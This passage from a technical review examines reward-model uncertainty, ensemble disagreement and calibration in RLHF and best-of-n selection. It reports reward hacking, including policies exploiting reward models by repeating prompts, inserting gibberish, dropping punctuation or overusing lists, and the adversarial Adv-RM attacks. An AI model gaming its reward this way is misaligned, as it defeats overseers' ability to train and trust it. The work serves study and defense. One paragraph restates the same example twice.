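| Variance between policies, 2025 | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting policy, 2025 | 29% | 5% |

Variance-weighted training gave much more consistent policies in both years, but its effect on their quality differed. In 2024, the starting policy scored 0.19, so variance-weighted training lost 80% of the improvement over it. If the 2024 rewards were normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-weighted policies would have been worse than the starting policy, compared with 27% of the standard ones. The 2025 results clearly favor variance-weighted training, since it made the policies more consistent without a significant difference in the means.

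Even so, the 2025 result is weak evidence about reward errors. All 80 policies in each group trained on the average of the same ten heads, so the spread between policies came from randomness in policy training. An error in that average would have affected every policy. As printed, the 2025 objective also weights the KL term by a variance that averages more than 4, while the standard objective gives it a weight of 1. Part of the greater consistency may therefore come from a stronger penalty, regardless of what the variance measures. A fair control would use a constant penalty of the same average strength.

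The 2025 experiments also included Qwen and Mistral policies with up to 7 billion parameters. For these, a prompted language model gave a range of scores that different people might assign to a text's style, and the width of the range determined the variance. That width measures expected disagreement between people, which is label noise, not epistemic uncertainty. The midpoint of the same model's range served as the true reward, so these runs could not reveal errors in that model's judgment.

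Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a variance-weighted constraint makes a policy less likely to do worse than its starting point. In a 2025 simulation with three possible responses and known variances, the method lowered that risk from 39% to 0.15%. However, the proof assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent between responses, and a tendency to overrate every long summary violates both assumptions.

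### Larger models and human verdicts

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues ran similar experiments with much larger models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on human preference data and trained a policy of the same size against them. They compared their own method, Adv-RM, with a single reward model, an ensemble's mean, and an ensemble's mean minus the disagreement among its members. All members started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment did not test ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

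Adv-RM trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It then pairs about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary ones, marks the ordinary response in each pair as preferred, adds the pairs to the training data, and trains a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A policy trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model, and training was more stable than with either ensemble. Two larger language models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as judges. The procedure took about three times as much compute as standard training.

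Adv-RM scored 83.99 on RewardBench, compared with 83.29 for ordinary reward training. The two reward models were hard to tell apart on fixed comparisons, even though they behaved very differently under optimization.

Bukharin and colleagues also used simulated labels to measure when disagreement indicates a bad response. The correlation between disagreement and true reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so penalizing disagreement would have added mostly noise. The correlation was −0.70 on responses that Adv-RM generated to provoke disagreement. However, the paper uses the same symbol for simple disagreement and for a measure that also rises when the second model gives a low score, so the −0.70 may partly reflect those low scores. The pattern could still help explain why penalizing disagreement did little in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests, where the policy stayed close to ordinary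 text.

People judged some of the exploits. The team attacked three public reward models and counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one while the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives success rates in percent. The standard errors suggest that the rates from human judges are based on roughly 50 pairs per model.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
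|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation. Llama 405B missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron, the one reward model from its own family, but caught those on the other two. One case can't establish the cause, but it is consistent with the concern that a judge misses the same errors as a related reward model. Such a judge would have rated a policy much higher than people did.

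Most of these attacks failed against the other reward models, which is why disagreement could reveal them. Adv-RM's developers acknowledge that it cannot find an error that both of its reward models make. The same limit applies to the method in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), which trains two policies to search for pairs worth labeling. One writes a response meant to leave an ensemble in agreement, and the other sees that response and writes an alternative meant to maximize disagreement. With a simulated source of true preferences, this search increased the share of pairs on which disagreement was high and the ensemble's average preference was wrong. Formenti and colleagues still call the link between disagreement and error heuristic, because members can agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their average is right.

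Evaluators from different developers should be more diverse than five T5 models that differ only in their seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. They asked each model, without training it on human labels, whether a solution to a school math problem was correct. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes", and they used the known answers to check whether the policy had really improved. One evaluator was the policy itself, which changed during training.

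Averaging log probabilities gives a dissenting evaluator a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one puts it at 0.01, the reward is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 for four evaluators at 0.5. Even so, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

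Supplying correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and gave it the true answers to a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

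## Why better calibration need not give a better policy

Halving a reward model's calibration error may do little for the policy it trains. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on math problems with two rewards built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One came from an ordinary judge and was the probability of "correct" in the model's next-word prediction. The other took this probability from a specially trained output layer. They calibrated both the same way on the same kind of labeled answers.

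On the answers the policies wrote during training, the ECE was 0.141 for the ordinary judge and 0.074 for the other reward. Yet the policy trained with the ordinary judge solved 75.5% of the test problems and the policy trained with the other reward solved 76.8%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 3.1 points. A policy trained on random rewards solved only 72.8%, so the choice of reward did affect performance on this task. Several mechanisms can produce such a result, and the experiments partly distinguish between them.

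### Corrections that change no choices

Temperature scaling divides every reward by a constant T, which never changes the winner of best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning the objective becomes

average reward / T − β · KL = (1/T) · (average reward − βT · KL)

The factor 1/T doesn't affect which policy is best, so training on the corrected rewards with a KL weight of β has the same optimum as training on the original rewards with a weight of βT. With T = 2 and β = 0.05, for example, a developer could get the same optimum by keeping the original rewards and setting β to 0.1. A developer who tries several KL weights is therefore already testing the effect of changing T.

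GRPO removes even this effect, because T cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant that skips this division so that the scale of the probabilities would matter.

Similarly, tuning λ can compensate for standard deviations that are all wrong by the same factor. Coste and colleagues used the simulated judge to help choose λ, which would have hidden any such error. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for miscalibration in this way. If developers instead set λ to its theoretical value of 1/(2β), an error in the scale of the standard deviations changes the policy.

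Nonlinear corrections to the rewards can matter more, because they can change which plan has the higher average reward even when they preserve the order of individual episodes. Suppose a robot arm's plan A always produces an episode with a predicted success probability of 0.70, while plan B produces episodes rated 0.95 or 0.40 with equal chance. Plan B averages 0.675, so plan A looks better. If recalibration raises 0.40 to 0.50 and changes nothing else, plan B's average rises to 0.725 and plan B looks better. The same correction would change nothing when best-of-n sampling picks the highest-rated response from a fixed set of text responses, because their order stays the same.

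Bayesian optimization provides a larger test. It searches for the best input to an unknown function, using a model's estimate and uncertainty to choose each new measurement. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, ran 1,000 searches with each of four types of model, with and without recalibration. The table gives the regret (the shortfall from the best possible value) and the calibration error on test data after the search.

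| Model | Calibration error, before / after | Final regret, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017 / 0.012 | 0.0013 / 0.0012 |
| Ensemble | 0.024 / 0.017 | 0.0022 / 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.039 / 0.014 | 0.0316 / 0.0396 |
| Variational network | 0.119 / 0.078 | 0.5614 / 0.5858 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of every model but did not generally improve the search. Each correction applied one curve to all inputs, so it could not show where in the input space the model was wrong.

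Across all four models, calibration error on randomly drawn data and regret had a correlation of 0.28, but this came from differences between types of model, because the variational network was both badly calibrated and bad at searching. Within each type, the positive correlation disappeared, and for the variational network the correlation was −0.23.

*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared fifteen models on searches for molecules and materials. On every benchmark, the better-calibrated models tended to have more regret, with correlations ranging from −0.88 to −0.08. On the benchmarks that described molecules by numerical features, the Gaussian processes were among the best calibrated but also among the worst at searching. This may be because a model that fits poorly can still be well calibrated if its reported uncertainty is correspondingly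 large.

The evidence from these searches applies only partly to policy training, because a fixed reward model gets no new measurements to correct its errors.

### Average errors and extreme choices

Calibration averages over many responses, but optimization looks for the few with the highest scores. Imagine 1,000 responses of equal true reward. The reward model's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 990 of the responses and 2 for the other ten. The typical error over the whole set is

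√(0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 2²) = 0.22

Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and a reward model's scoring errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 990 of them and 2 for the other ten. The root-mean-square error is about 0.22, so a model that assigns an uncertainty of 0.22 to every response predicts the average squared error correctly. On average, the highest error is about 0.32 among the 990 and 3.1 among the ten, and best-of-1,000 sampling picks one of the ten 99.7% of the time. An uncertainty penalty that subtracts 0.22, or any multiple of it, from every score doesn't change which response is picked.

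In this case the mistake does no harm, because all the responses are equally good. But if each of the ten were a full point worse than the rest, one of them would still win about 95% of the time.

Now let the model state the correct uncertainty for each response, 0.1 or 2. The result depends on how many standard deviations the developer subtracts:

| Standard deviations subtracted | One of the ten wins, uniform uncertainty | One of the ten wins, correct uncertainty |
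|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1.3% |

Correct uncertainties make the penalty work, but subtracting one standard deviation is far from enough, because the best of ten errors is usually larger than that. A Bayesian estimate would remove the bad picks without any penalty. If the model assumes that true rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, it multiplies each score's distance from the average by

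0.1² / (0.1² + error variance)

This factor is 0.5 for the 990 reliable scores and 0.0025 for the ten unreliable ones. The largest unreliable score falls from about 3.1 to 0.008, well below the best reliable score, at 0.16.

Intervals with a coverage guarantee can fail in the same way as the uniform uncertainty. An interval of ±0.17 around every score contains the true reward for 90% of the 1,000 responses, but for only 7% of the ten that matter. Pan and colleagues recognize this problem, which is why they want coverage for each response instead of on average. Their policy update also depends on differences in uncertainty. If all responses in a group have the same noise variance, the update multiplies every GRPO advantage by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change.

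Gleave and Irving's ensembles fit this account. Their averaged predictions were well calibrated, but the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. In simulations with known reward variances, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that using those variances made the policies' true returns more consistent, especially when the reward variances differed widely. The variance of the returns fell by a factor of 16 when the reward variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only by a factor of 1.5 when they ranged from 3 to 10.

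### The unifying account of reward uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues' theory gives the same conclusion in a formula. Their adversary lowers a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ² to μ − σ²/(2β). If the KL penalty has the same weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability · e^(μ/β) · e^(−σ²/(2β²))

If σ² is the same for every response, so is the last factor, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Otherwise, it lowers the odds of responses with a larger σ². With β = 1, the odds of a response with a standard deviation of 2 are divided by 7.4 relative to one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1.

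The theory also shows that correct means and variances may not be enough. Take two responses scored by five reward models:

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus half the variance | Exact formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.05 | −1.43 | 0.72 |
| −2.8, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.05 | −1.43 | −1.21 |

The variance penalty treats the two responses alike, because it does not depend on whether the outlying score is higher or lower than the others. The exact formula gives much more weight to a low outlier, since the adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, so it scores the second response lower. That is right if the outlier reflects a real flaw that the other scores do not, but if the outlier is a mistake, the formula discards a good response.

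It is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution from five ensemble members, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. With few members, the exact formula also tends to give too high a reward, because a small ensemble often misses the rare low scores that would lower it.

The variance of the reward estimates can help policy training only if it tracks the real epistemic uncertainty. Poor calibration may come partly from labels that don't record how strong a preference is. Recording annotators' confidence and training with a loss that uses it, such as the Brier score, should improve calibration, but the theory doesn't establish how much this would improve a policy.

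### Errors that the members share

An ensemble's disagreement can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Write each member's error on a response as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all members and uᵢ is particular to member i. Let the total variance be σ² and the correlation between two members' errors be ρ. Then c has variance ρσ², and each uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k members divides the particular part by k and leaves the common part alone, while in the differences between members the common part cancels:

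- error variance of the ensemble's mean: σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)
- visible variance between members: σ²(1 − ρ)

Suppose an ensemble has k = 5 members, whose errors each have standard deviation σ = 1 and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.9. The mean of their scores then has a typical error of 0.96, but the scores have a spread of only 0.32. Adding members would hardly help, since even an infinite number would leave an error of 0.95. Averaging these five members reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.09 independent ones would.

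The next table shows how this affects best-of-100 sampling when true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and all variables are Gaussian. A single reward model would raise quality by 1.77.

| Correlation ρ | Real error | Visible spread | Gain in true quality | Overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.81 | 1.66 |

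As the errors of the ensemble's members become more correlated, the ensemble overrates its top-scoring response more but its members disagree less, so it looks most certain when its error is largest.

A developer with held-out labels could discover that the spread is three times too small and triple it, which would fix the calibration on average. But if the members share large errors on only some responses, tripling the spread would not single out those responses, because the members still agree on them.

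*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can identify an error that all ensemble members share. If every member gives responses with lists an extra point, lists may really make a response one point better, or they may be worthless and every member overrates them by one point. The scores and the disagreement between members are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies exploited an error of roughly this kind when they learned to write lists in about half their answers.

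Disagreement between ensemble members can also be too large, because their rewards can differ by constant offsets. *RewardUQ* removes these offsets by centering, and Afrin and Shihab's formula for expected disagreement has a separate term for them.

The paper also bounds the damage from best-of-n sampling. If the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

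√(2v · log n)

plus any constant offset, and the expected loss of quality compared with the best available response is at most twice that. For the last row of the table the bound on overstatement is 2.91, compared with an actual value of 1.66. The slow growth with n is reassuring, but the assumptions exclude the most worrying cases. A few responses with enormous shared errors, like the ten above, would violate the bound unless v were large enough to cover them. Afrin and Shihab also caution that it does not cover a policy whose training changes the distribution of errors.

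Penalizing disagreement between ensemble members reduced overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so shared errors can't be the whole explanation. Errors particular to individual members must have caused a good part of the problem there.

### What happened with real evaluators

Measuring shared error requires a standard of quality, and an imperfect standard distorts the result. If a judge's own error has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors, it enters every comparison between a member and the judge, so it looks like an error that all the members share. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, but measuring it against a judge with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.63. Using two judges with independent errors, and keeping only the part of their measurements that varied together, brought the estimate back to 0.62.

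Real judges are unlikely to be so convenient. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor judge of the open-ended answers. A judge can also share the ensemble members' errors, which hides those errors instead of exaggerating them.

Afrin and Shihab then turned to school math problems, where the correct answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and five public reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, the success rates for the chosen answer were:

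| Rule for choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

The last two reward-model rules beat the mean by one problem out of 120. Using all five models instead of one gained 2.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and clearly reduced the overstatement. Averaging also brought most of the benefit in the earlier best-of-n results. However, the small language model rarely produced a correct answer, so the test had little power to separate the rules. In a separate test, averaging four reward models from three families helped only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

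The pilot experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model in the training loop. The preferred response in each pair was the one with the higher mean score from an ensemble of reward models. One group of policies trained on the prompts where the ensemble's members disagreed most, and the other trained on random prompts.

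In the pilot, a held-out judge scored the high-disagreement policies higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 across three training seeds. The average is 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The paper's exact test could not have given a significant result with three seeds, because all three differences would have the same sign a quarter of the time even if the method made no difference. The pilot also used disagreement to choose training prompts, not to lower rewards, so it has little bearing on conservative scores.

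### When the reward makes little difference

Some experiments could not have shown a benefit from calibration. Zhou and Bıyık's five methods trained similar policies, perhaps partly because a constant reward works almost as well as the true one on several of the standard robot tasks.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model learns slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses it is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so it rises tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a worse policy, within a fixed number of steps, than a less accurate model with more widely spaced scores. They confirmed this pattern with models of up to 8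 billion parameters, and in some experiments a learned reward trained a better policy than the true reward did.

This qualifies the earlier argument about temperature. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides their variance by 100, so unless the algorithm standardizes the rewards, the policy may still be far from its optimum when training stops. A well-calibrated but highly uncertain reward model should also give similar scores to most responses, which could slow the policy's training.

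In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from them under either reward. When exactly one of the eight was correct, the better-calibrated reward ranked that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. That advantage is in ranking, so even if the policy trained with this reward had been clearly better, the result would not have shown that calibration was responsible.

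The team also trained a policy only on problems that it usually failed. On these problems, the reward model gave an average success probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy scored 74.1%, slightly worse than the 75.3% of one trained with the answer key, though the difference was again within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, so rewards that are all too high by the same amount would do no harm. A more likely cause is the small gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, including partial credit for good steps, whereas the answer key gave 1 and 0.

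A KL penalty can also substitute for a better uncertainty estimate. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses are badly overrated. A policy within a KL distance of 0.1 can raise that share to at most about 8%, whatever the reward model's scores are. Reaching 50% requires a distance of at least 1.6. If the penalty keeps the distance within 0.1, even a perfect uncertainty estimate can remove few bad responses. This explanation fails for heavily optimized policies, whose KL distance reached 200 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Coste and colleagues also found that a single reward model needed a much stronger penalty than an ensemble and led to a lower final true reward.

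Finally, variation between runs can hide a real difference between policies. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one trained policy twice and got 74.9% and 73.9%, a gap almost as large as the 1.3 points between the policies trained with their two rewards. They trained only one policy per reward, so their interval leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large. Among the 80 policies trained with a standard penalty in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the true reward had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.28. An average over three such policies would have a standard error of 0.16.

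### When calibration does help

Calibration is most useful when a decision depends on the probability itself and not just on the ranking. Examples include Park and colleagues' rule for how many solutions to generate and the choice to accept or reject an episode. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) work out how much recalibration can improve such decisions.

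Suppose a developer wants to keep each episode that is more likely than not to succeed. The reward model gives every episode in a group a 0.6 probability of success, but only 40% of them succeed. Half of the episodes have a true probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.1.

| Decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Keep all, as the stated 0.6 suggests | 40% |
| Reject all, after recalibrating to 0.4 | 60% |
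| Keep the half at 0.7 and reject the half at 0.1 | 80% |

Recalibration recovers half of the loss. The rest comes from treating different episodes as if they were the same. Recalibration would recover all of the loss if every episode in the group had a true probability below 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the stated probability can do better than recalibration. They also show that when the true success rate rises with the stated probability, moving the threshold works just as well as recalibrating. In the example, the developer could keep only episodes with a stated probability above the level at which half succeed.

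Recalibration may also help if it continues as the data change. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) updated the correction after each new measurement in Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process. The search found better values, sometimes in fewer steps. Those results are averages over only five runs, whereas Foldager and colleagues ran 1,000 searches per model and saw no general benefit. They point to the small number of labels. With 100 labels, an observed frequency of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a correction can add as much error as it removes.

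Continually recalibrating a reward model would mean collecting labels on the policy's latest responses. The same labels could be used to retrain the reward model, an approach Wolf and colleagues found effective. Recalibration would have to work better than retraining to justify its use.

For sequential decisions, a model must also capture how its errors are related. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared methods by the quality of their joint predictions, which are predictions for several inputs at once, and found that this quality was essential to good sequential decisions. Suppose two models both give every episode of a new kind a 0.5 probability of success. One treats the outcomes as independent. The other gives a 0.5 probability that all the episodes succeed and a 0.5 probability that they all fail. The two models have the same ECE, because ECE uses only the predictions for individual episodes.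 But one label determines the outcomes of all the other episodes under the second model and gives no information about them under the first. An algorithm that chooses which episodes to label needs to distinguish these cases.
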